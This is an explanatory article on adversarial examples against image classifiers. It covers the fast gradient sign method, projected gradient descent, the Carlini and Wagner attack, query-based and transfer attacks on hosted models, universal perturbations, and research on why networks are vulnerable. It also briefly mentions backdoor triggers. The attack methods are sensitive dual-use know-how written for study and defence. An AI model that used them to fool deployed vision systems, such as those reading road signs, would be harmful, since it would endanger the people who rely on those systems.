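# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: physical stickers, adversarial training and its accuracy cost

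## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an image, or a physical object in front of a camera, that somebody has altered so that a computer vision model misclassifies it while a person still recognizes it correctly. The alteration may be a change to the pixels too faint to notice, or it may be in plain view, like a sticker on a road sign. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary for research on such attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example as a modified test input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave once it is in use. This definition doesn't require that a person still recognize the input correctly. Work on images needs that condition, because otherwise a photograph of a cat repainted as a dog would count.

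Security is the most obvious reason to study adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who wants a self-driving car to misread a sign, though a footnote adds that such an attacker may have little financial motive. The paper also describes attacks as useful for finding a system's worst-case behavior and for measuring how differently people and machines see.

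### From pixels to a label

A classifier gives an image one label from a fixed list, whereas a detector finds and labels the separate objects within a scene. The classifier receives the image as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in much of this research, each image is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* stores each number as one byte, so every value is a whole number from 0 to 255. The classifier computes a score for each of the ten classes, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

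The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, then adds up the results and a fixed offset. A slide from Stanford's computer vision course CS231n (2025) shows this calculation for a four-pixel image with values 56, 231, 24 and 2.

| Class | Weights on the four pixels | Offset | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 2.0 | 1.1 | −96.8 |
| Dog | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 3.2 | 437.9 |
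| Ship | 0, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3 | −1.2 | 60.75 |

The label is "dog". (The slide shows 61.95 for the ship, which is the sum before the offset.) A deep neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with a nonlinear step between layers, and may have millions of weights, but it also produces one score per class.

Training sets the weights using a loss function, which measures how wrong the scores are across the training data (University of Washington course, *Lecture 3*). The usual loss function for classifiers converts the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The loss is about 0.1 if the correct class gets 90%, 2.3 if it gets 10%, and 4.6 if it gets 1%.

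The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes when each number in the calculation increases slightly. Training uses the gradient for the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and use the gradient for the pixels to adjust the image so that the loss rises. Most methods of computing an attack start from this pixel gradient.

In the four-pixel example, the slopes of the dog score are the dog weights. Lowering each of the first three pixels by 8 reduces that score by 8 × (1.5 + 1.3 + 2.1) = 39.2. The dog score drops to 398.7 and the ship score to 57.15. The label is still "dog", so this perturbation does not produce an adversarial example.

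### The definition and the budget

Write x for the original image, y for its true label and f(x) for the label the classifier gives. An adversarial example is then an image x′ for which

x′ = x + δ, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and f(x′) ≠ y.

Here δ is the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values. The bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the whole list with one number. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. x′ must also be a valid image, with no pixel value below 0 or above the maximum, though papers often leave this condition unstated.

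The formula uses the budget in place of human judgement about what an image shows. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended models, note that researchers normally choose the permitted changes so that y remains the true label of every image they allow. Nobody then has to check that each x′ still shows a cat. Many papers also require the model to have classified the original correctly, but some do not, as Carlini and colleagues point out. Without that requirement, an image that the model already got wrong satisfies the formula with δ = 0.

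Most papers measure the size of the change δ with one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of ε = 8/255 in this norm allows all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image to change at once, each by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of the range. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of δ. The common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

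These two budgets allow different perturbations. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 evenly over 3,072 values can move each by only 2.3 steps out of 255. With the same budget, the attacker could instead move about 254 of the values by 8 steps each, or one value by half the full range. A perturbation that moves every value by the full 8 steps has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. A model's result under one norm therefore cannot substitute for its result under the other.

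Neither norm is a good model of human eyesight or of what an attacker with a printer can do. Carlini and colleagues call such budgets "highly limited", but defend them on the grounds that researchers can test a precise limit, and that a model which fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. Resisting small bounded changes does not, however, imply resisting realistic attacks. A sticker changes a few pixels by far more than an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows and leaves the rest unchanged, so robustness within that limit does not guarantee robustness to stickers.

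### What the attacker knows and wants

The budget is one part of a threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants to achieve, may change and knows.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so the condition is f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, which *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes as y*, so the condition is f(x′) = y*. On CIFAR-10, nine labels satisfy the untargeted condition and only one satisfies the targeted condition. For example, an attack on a stop sign is untargeted if any other label will do, and targeted if the classifier must label it a speed limit of 45.

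Attacks differ in what the attacker can change, as well as in the size of δ. Most laboratory attacks edit the pixel values directly, after the camera has captured the image. Someone attacking a car from the roadside can change only the object the camera sees, and can't control the distance, angle or light.

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack uses the model's weights, so it can compute exact gradients. A black-box attack works without the weights. The attacker may send the model images and observe its outputs; Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. Or the attacker may compute the perturbation on a different model and hope that it also works on the target. It often does, and this is called transfer. Vassilev and colleagues use the term gray-box for attacks between these two, where the attacker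 knows, for example, the architecture but not the weights.

Black-box attacks are more realistic, but researchers mostly evaluate defences against white-box attacks. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge should also survive one who knows less, but the reverse isn't true.

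A success rate of 90% could describe an untargeted white-box attack on pixels or a targeted black-box attack on a printed sign, which are very different achievements. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, says that success rates from different threat models cannot be directly compared.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the test sets

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget.

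Ideally, an image would count towards robust accuracy only if no permitted perturbation could change its label. Croce and colleagues explain that computing this exactly is intractable in general, and that for perturbations bounded by a norm the problem is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible at scale) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks and count the images that survive. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but an image that survives may still fail against a better attack, so the count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

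Three test sets recur:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck.
- CIFAR-100 has the same numbers of images at the same size, in 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images for each.
- ImageNet, in the form that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, is the standard large collection. It has 1,000 classes, over a million training images and 50,000 validation images, which researchers normally use for testing because, as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains, the labels of the official test images are not public.

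The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the best published clean accuracies for models with no defence as 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet.

### The discovery

People were evading learned classifiers well before anyone tried it on deep networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers on getting junk mail past spam filters. Those filters were linear and used weighted sums like the one in the table above. According to *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, specialists generally knew by 2010 that linear classifiers were vulnerable, and hope was growing that nonlinear ones would hold up better.

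Two groups independently undermined that hope in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to attack both linear and nonlinear classifiers in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013, posted online in 2017). As a demonstration, they altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier read it as a 7, though the result looked only faintly like a 7.

Biggio and colleagues' main experiment used PDF files carrying malicious code. The detectors classified files by counts of keywords in their structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any. Adding five to ten was almost always enough to get a file past a linear detector. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a copy on only 100 files. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade at first because their gradients were close to zero over large regions, which stalled the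 attack's search. The search progressed again when the researchers added a term that made the file more closely resemble legitimate ones.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image, measured in the ℓ2 norm, that would make a network give a label they had chosen. One target was AlexNet, a well-known network trained on ImageNet. They took photographs it had classified correctly and altered them until it labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, or less than two steps on a scale from 0 to 255, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. They report producing adversarial examples for every network they studied and every image they tried.

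Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples can transfer, meaning that examples made for one network can fool another. On MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, they computed examples against one small network and tested them on another with fewer units per layer. The second network misclassified 20.3% of them, while random noise of a larger average size caused no errors. Across all their pairs of digit models, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, so transfer was unreliable.

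### Errors, bad weather and tampered training data

Every classifier makes mistakes on unaltered images. The model with 99.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 misclassifies 50 of the 10,000 test images, and the model with 91.00% accuracy on ImageNet misclassifies about 4,500 of 50,000. Many of those images are presumably hard or odd, while an attacker can start from an easy image that the model classified correctly.

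Blur, snow, fog and sensor noise alter the image, often much more visibly than an attack does, but they aren't designed to cause a wrong answer. Adversarial perturbations are, which is why Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe them as "intentionally worst-case". Szegedy and colleagues compared the two kinds of change on images of digits. When they added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced accuracy to 0%.

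For the same reason, researchers measure the two kinds of robustness differently. They average over many types and strengths of corruption for natural damage, but they need the worst case for attacks, and random trials are a bad way to find it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests would have about a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, but an attacker searching for one might find it straight away.

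Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker inserts or changes training images so that the finished model is faulty. One kind of poisoning plants a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until an image contains a trigger, such as a small white square. The model then gives the label the attacker chose. A backdoor trigger can look a lot like an adversarial sticker, but it works only on a model that somebody has already corrupted. An adversarial example works on a model trained honestly on clean data, which may score very well on every ordinary test.

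## How a small perturbation is computed

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues computed perturbations by solving a separate optimization problem for every image, which was slow. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a single step along the pixel gradient was often enough to cause a misclassification.

### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss for the pixels once. It then moves every pixel value by the whole budget, in whichever direction raises the loss:

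x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L is the list of slopes, one per pixel value, and "sign" keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. The sizes of the slopes can be ignored because an ℓ∞ budget lets each value move by up to ε whatever the others do, so changing one value less doesn't allow another to change more. If the loss changed linearly with the pixel values, no other perturbation within the budget would raise it more. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wanted label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

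Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with a photograph of a panda. They set ε to 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

Their other early results, on MNIST digits, used much larger perturbations, with ε = 0.25. That is a quarter of the range from black to white and about eight times the 8/255 now usual on CIFAR-10. A linear classifier's error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

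### A worked example

A linear classifier can sort CIFAR-10 images into dogs and cats by scoring each image with a weighted sum of its 3,072 pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1. A positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a photograph of a dog scores 0.5.

The attacker wants to lower the score and can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or about 0.0314. Where the weight is +0.01, the attacker darkens the value by 0.0314, and where it is −0.01, the attacker brightens the value by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by 3,072 × 0.000314 = 0.96. The score drops from 0.5 to −0.46, and the label becomes "cat".

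Now suppose someone changes each value by the same 8 steps but tosses a coin to choose the direction. About half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The sum of n such random changes is typically about √n times the size of one change, and √3,072 is about 55, so the score typically moves by 55 × 0.000314 = 0.017. The score almost always stays between 0.45 and 0.55, and the label stays "dog".

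The two perturbations are exactly the same size in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm, yet the aligned one has 55 times the effect. In general, with n inputs and weights of average size m, an aligned perturbation moves the score by εmn, as Goodfellow and colleagues show, and a random one by roughly εm√n. The advantage is √n, so it grows with the resolution. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, it is about 388. (A real image would give slightly less, because a pixel that is already almost black can't get much darker.)

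### Projected gradient descent

The loss of a deep network curves, so the slopes at the original image may be wrong by the time every value has moved by ε. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The version in *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library of attacks, works like this:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value.
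2. Compute the gradient at the current image, and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the budget: if a value is now more than ε from the original, reset it to the nearest permitted value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

For example, with a budget of 8, a pixel value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103 and α is 2. If the slope stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the slope then turns negative because the other pixels have changed, the value goes back to 106, a correction FGSM can't make because it takes only one step.

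Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compared FGSM with PGD on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on unperturbed images was 95.2%. With ε = 8/255, FGSM reduced accuracy to 32.7%, seven steps of PGD to 4.1%, and twenty steps to 3.5%.

PGD climbs from a random start, so it could get stuck on a low peak in the loss. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart, but the final losses were almost the same, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledge that the experiment can't rule out a rare, much higher peak that all the runs missed. They also used PGD to generate images for training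 a defended model.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD look for the most damaging perturbation within a given budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, finding the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. In the ℓ2 version, the attack minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

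The first term is the squared size of the perturbation. The function f measures how far the classifier is from giving the target label. It equals the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, or zero if the target's score is the highest. If the highest other score is 9 and the target's score is 4, f is 5.

The constant c sets the weight of the second term. If c is too small, the objective is lowest when the image is unchanged. If c is too large, the optimizer moves too quickly toward the target label and changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, narrowing the range each time, with up to 10,000 optimization steps per value. They also wrote each pixel value as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and optimized w, which keeps the value between 0 and 1. They then rounded the pixel values to multiples of 1/255. Most earlier work had ignored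 rounding, but these perturbations were so small that rounding could undo them.

Szegedy and colleagues had already minimized a sum of this form, with the ordinary training loss as f. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f and found the training loss to be the worst. The best candidate produced perturbations about a third as large.

The choice of f mattered even more against defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Distillation made the network's raw scores roughly 100 times larger. This pushed the probabilities computed from them so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient of the loss rounded to zero, and attacks that followed the gradient made no progress. The Carlini and Wagner attack uses the raw scores directly, and it succeeded on every image.

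They also compared attacks on Inception-v3, an undefended ImageNet network, with target labels chosen at random. FGSM reached the target on only 2% of images, even with the best ε they could find for each one. An iterated version of FGSM reached it on 99%, with an average ℓ∞ change of 0.01. Their own ℓ∞ attack reached it on 100%, with an average change of 0.006, or about 1.5 on the 0–255 pixel scale. So most of the gain in success rate over FGSM came from taking many steps, and the more elaborate objective mainly made the perturbation smaller. On a CIFAR-10 network with 80% clean accuracy, their ℓ2 attack needed an average change of 0.33, well below the usual budget of 0.5.

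### Attacks that query the model

An attacker without the weights may be able to estimate the gradient from the scores the model returns. The simplest method changes one pixel value at a time, which takes more than 3,000 queries to estimate one gradient for a CIFAR-10 image. Changing all the values at once in random directions can take fewer queries. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) used a method of this kind, natural evolution strategies, in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. At each step, it draws 20 random patterns, tries adding and subtracting each one, and uses the results to estimate how to change the image.

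*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses no gradient. The ℓ∞ version starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour value in a stripe by ε. It then picks a square at a random position and sets the shift in each colour there to plus or minus ε at random. It queries the model and keeps the square only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class has shrunk. Then it tries another square. The squares get smaller as the attack goes on, and it stops as soon as the label changes.

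On ImageNet, Square Attack needed about a third to a half as many queries as the best comparable attack of the time. It also works on defences that only hide or flatten the gradient, which is one reason AutoAttack, the standard set of attacks for measuring robust accuracy, includes it.

Some models return only a label, which makes them harder to attack. The label stays the same until the image crosses a boundary between classes, so the attacker can't tell from most queries whether the last change helped.

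Newer methods are designed to make better use of each query. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) describes an attack that trains a small network to propose perturbations and updates it 120 times between queries. The experiments stop at 10,000 queries per image, which is common practice, and the average query count covers only successful attacks. An attack that fails on all the hard images can therefore have a low average, so the query count means little without the success rate.

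### Attacks that transfer from a substitute

A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a second model, called a substitute. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used this approach against models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google. The researchers had created these models on their own accounts, so they were not attacking anyone's working product. For each target, they generated synthetic inputs, had the target label them, trained a substitute on the labeled inputs, and computed adversarial examples on the substitute. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of these examples, Amazon's 96.19% and Google's 88.94%.

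#### Why transfer happens

Transfer happens because models trained for the same task often have similar gradients. In the 2016 attack, the substitutes' gradients correlated with the targets'. Mądry and colleagues trained one network twice from different random starting weights and found that the two gradients for the same image pointed in somewhat similar directions, while gradients for unrelated images did not.

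The dog-and-cat classifier shows why a substitute only somewhat similar to the target can be enough. Suppose the target also has weights of size 0.01, and their signs agree with the substitute's at 60% of the pixel values. A perturbation computed on the substitute then pushes the target's score the right way at 60% of the values and the wrong way at 40%. The net effect is about 0.19, which is a fifth of the 0.96 the attacker could achieve with the target's own weights but still eleven times the effect of random noise. That is enough to change the label of an image that scored 0.1, but not one that scored 0.5.

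*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) traces the similarity to how networks arrange the features they have learned. In its experiments, pairs of models with closely matching arrangements shared 98% of successful attacks, and partially matching pairs shared 33%. Pairs trained on data with uncorrelated features, which gave the two models no common structure to learn, shared 5%.

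#### How reliable it is

An attacker does best when the target is almost identical to the substitute. In Mądry and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, PGD examples computed on one ordinary network reduced the accuracy of an independently trained copy to 0.0%. The researchers chose copies because these were likely the worst case for the defender.

Perturbations computed on one model are much less effective against models with a different design. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran dozens of attacks under the same conditions, computing untargeted perturbations for 1,000 ImageNet-style images on ResNet-50 and testing them on other models. ResNet-50, VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and learn how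 the patches relate. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each model misclassified.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (the substitute) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Iterated FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
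| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

Iterated FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, almost always fools the substitute, but its perturbations transfer to other models less well than those from a single step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, in which the extra steps exploit quirks of ResNet-50 that other models don't share. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) likewise describes a substitute's gradient as a mixture of a part common to many models and a part specific to the substitute, with the specific part mostly in the fine detail.

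The better methods are designed to keep only the part of the gradient that different models share. Momentum averages the gradient over successive steps. MEF searches for a region where the loss is high all around, so that a slightly different model will probably misclassify the image too. OPS computes gradients under many random transformations and small disturbances. Its perturbations succeed on 90.6% of images even when they are computed on a convolutional network and used against a transformer.

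Transfer looks easier on this benchmark than under the usual tests because the budget is 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet limit, and because the success rate includes any images that the target would have misclassified without an attack. Some of the 7.5% for ViT may therefore be ordinary error.

An attack's success also depends on which model is the substitute and which is the target. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that three methods using a vision transformer as the substitute fooled Inception-v3 on 73.5% to 79.8% of images, while attacks computed on Inception-v3 did far worse against a vision transformer.

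*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied classifiers that separate real images from faked ones. For one attack, transfer depended mainly on whether the two models had the same underlying network, but for a variant of the Carlini and Wagner attack, it depended more on whether they had the same pretraining and training data. This is a concern for companies that build different products on the same public model.

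Fernandez and colleagues found a similar result in three vision-language models for driving, which take in camera images and describe in words what the car should do. They placed visible patterns on simulated bus shelters and billboards, so the study did not test small perturbations. When patterns made for one model were used on another, their success rate was 73% to 91% of their rate on the original model. They transferred better between models with related image encoders.

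An attacker can also improve transfer by using a robust substitute, meaning a model trained to resist attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared ordinary and robust ImageNet models, using an attack designed for transfer and a budget of 16/255. Ordinary targets kept 32.88% accuracy against examples from ordinary substitutes and 26.58% against examples from robust ones. The gap was much wider for robust targets, which kept 48.09% and 13.16% respectively. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports the same pattern for plain PGD, which transferred weakly except between robust classifiers.

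Mądry and colleagues concluded in 2017 that robust training reduces the transfer of adversarial examples between networks. Their robust network kept 64.2% accuracy against examples from a robust copy, whereas the accuracy of the ordinary copies fell to zero. But they allowed half the perturbation budget and compared networks of the same design, where attacks computed on ordinary networks transfer almost perfectly. Those attacks transfer much less well across different designs, and attacks computed on robust substitutes transfer better.

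### One perturbation for many images

The small-perturbation attacks described so far compute a new δ for each image. A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the classifier's label for most images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, build one from a set of sample images. They start with no perturbation and go through the images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, they find the smallest extra change that would, add it, and trim the total to keep it within the size limit. They repeat this over the whole set until the perturbation changes the label of a large enough share of the images.

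Perturbations computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with a limit of 10 steps out of 255, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of unseen images, depending on which of six networks was attacked. A perturbation computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, changed GoogLeNet's labels for more than 30% of unseen images. Many of the altered images received the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels cover unusually large regions of the space of possible images, so the same perturbation can move many different images into them.

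Universal perturbations also transferred to some extent between networks. One computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on each of the other five networks, while one computed on GoogLeNet changed 39% to 46%. All six were convolutional networks from 2016 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about transformers. An attacker can compute a universal perturbation before the camera takes a picture.

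## Why classifiers are open to these attacks

One perturbation can change the labels a classifier gives to most images, and it often works on several networks, so the weakness can't be specific to one photograph or one set of weights. Gorton and Lewis (2025) write in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that there is still no widely accepted explanation. The main candidates are that networks behave too much like linear classifiers, that decision boundaries in spaces with thousands of dimensions run close to most points, that the data contain predictive patterns people don't notice, and that networks pack too many features into too few dimensions.

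### Many small changes in a nearly linear model

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Researchers had first guessed that the networks were too nonlinear, and perhaps overfitted to their training data. A linear classifier with thousands of inputs is already vulnerable because tiny changes that push its output in the same direction add up, as in the dog-and-cat example. Deep networks have the same problem because engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train.

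Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits. When they moved an image of a 4 along the FGSM direction, the class scores were nearly piecewise linear in ε. The wrong label held over a wide range of ε, so adversarial examples occupy broad regions rather than rare pockets. Averaging twelve networks barely helped, and the ensemble still misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples made against it. If the networks' flaws were unrelated, averaging should have cancelled many of them.

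The researchers also tested a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that is confident only about images close to a stored pattern. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for the deep network.

The linear view also helps explain why different models often agree on the same wrong label. A simple linear classifier gave the same wrong label as the deep network on 84.6% of the digits that both misclassified. For the radial basis network, the figure was 54.3%.

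Linearity can't fully explain these attacks, though. Many small PGD steps reduce an ordinary network's accuracy far more than one FGSM step does, so the curvature of the loss matters a lot. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) adds that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Linearity also doesn't explain why training puts so much weight on directions that mean nothing to a person.

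### Boundaries in thousands of dimensions

A second explanation does not depend on the kind of model. Suppose data are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius 1, and a flat boundary through the centre puts half the surface in each class. In three dimensions, about 5% of the surface lies within 0.054 of the boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, about 99.7% does, even though two random points are typically 1.41 apart. A curved boundary that also splits the surface in half would have at least as much of the surface within that distance. An attacker who can move each point by an ℓ2 distance of 0.054 could therefore change nearly every label, whichever of these boundaries the classifier uses.

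Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the geometric argument may not fully apply to them. Ilyas and colleagues object that it can't fully explain adversarial examples in practice, because people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. Their adversarially trained network kept 70.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, while the ordinary network fell to 0%. If geometry forced every boundary to pass that close to nearly every image, nobody could have trained such a network. Geometry may still limit robustness at larger budgets.

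### Patterns that people don't notice

Ilyas and colleagues trace the weakness to the data. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not a person can see it.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

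and robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst permitted δ for every image:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Suppose a measure of a faint texture averages +0.1 on dogs and −0.1 on cats, so it helps a classifier tell ordinary images apart. An attacker who can shift it by 0.5 either way can move the dog average to −0.4 and the cat average to +0.4, so that the texture points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call useful features of this kind "non-robust".

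#### The relabelling experiment

Their central experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Pick a target class for each training image, and use PGD to perturb the image towards that class within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
3. Label the perturbed image as the target class. To a person, it is now an ordinary picture with the wrong label.
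4. Train a new network from scratch on these images only, and test it on the original, correctly labelled test images.

In one version, they picked the target class at random. In the other, they always used the next class in the list, so every image labelled "cat" looked like a bird and every image labelled "deer" looked like a cat. They repeated both on a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes. The table gives accuracy on the original test images.

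| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most telling result is in the last row, where the new network labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly and gave the shifted label to only 16.2%. A network that had learned from the visible shapes would call birds cats and score close to zero. The new network must therefore have learned mainly from the perturbations, and what it learned also worked on unperturbed photographs.

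As a control, Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations on a robust network, which should not rely on fragile patterns. The result reversed, with the new network labelling 5.8% of test images correctly and giving the shifted label to 65.5%.

They also tried to remove non-robust features from the training data. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until a robust network's internal activations matched those for the original. Ordinary training on the altered images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean images and 48.2% against adversarial perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.25. Under the same attack, ordinary training on the original images gave 4.5%, and ordinary training on images altered to match an ordinary network's activations gave 0.8%. The training method was the same in all three cases, so the difference came from the data. But the robust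 network used to build the set scored 82.5% under this attack, so much of its robustness did not carry over.

#### Objections and replies

The online journal *Distill* published several comments on the experiment in August 2019, along with a reply by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) in *Discussion and Author Responses*.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that a perturbation towards "cat" might add a little of what people recognize as a cat. A simple classifier restricted to robust features, trained on the random-target set, reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for guessing. So some of the 63.3% in the table probably came from robust features. On the next-class set the same classifier reached only 6.8%, and Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly explain most of the original result on that set. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they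 had designed the next-class version partly to rule out this leakage.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unperturbed, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the test set. Wallace attributed this to distillation, the transfer of one model's knowledge to another through its outputs, since the first network's mistakes reveal what it has learned.

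Engstrom and colleagues accept that something passes from one network to the other, but argue that it consists of features, patterns that help predict the correct label. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear on green backgrounds, which makes green a partly useful sign of a frog. If the first network's errors came from patterns that don't predict anything, a second network could not learn to classify from them.

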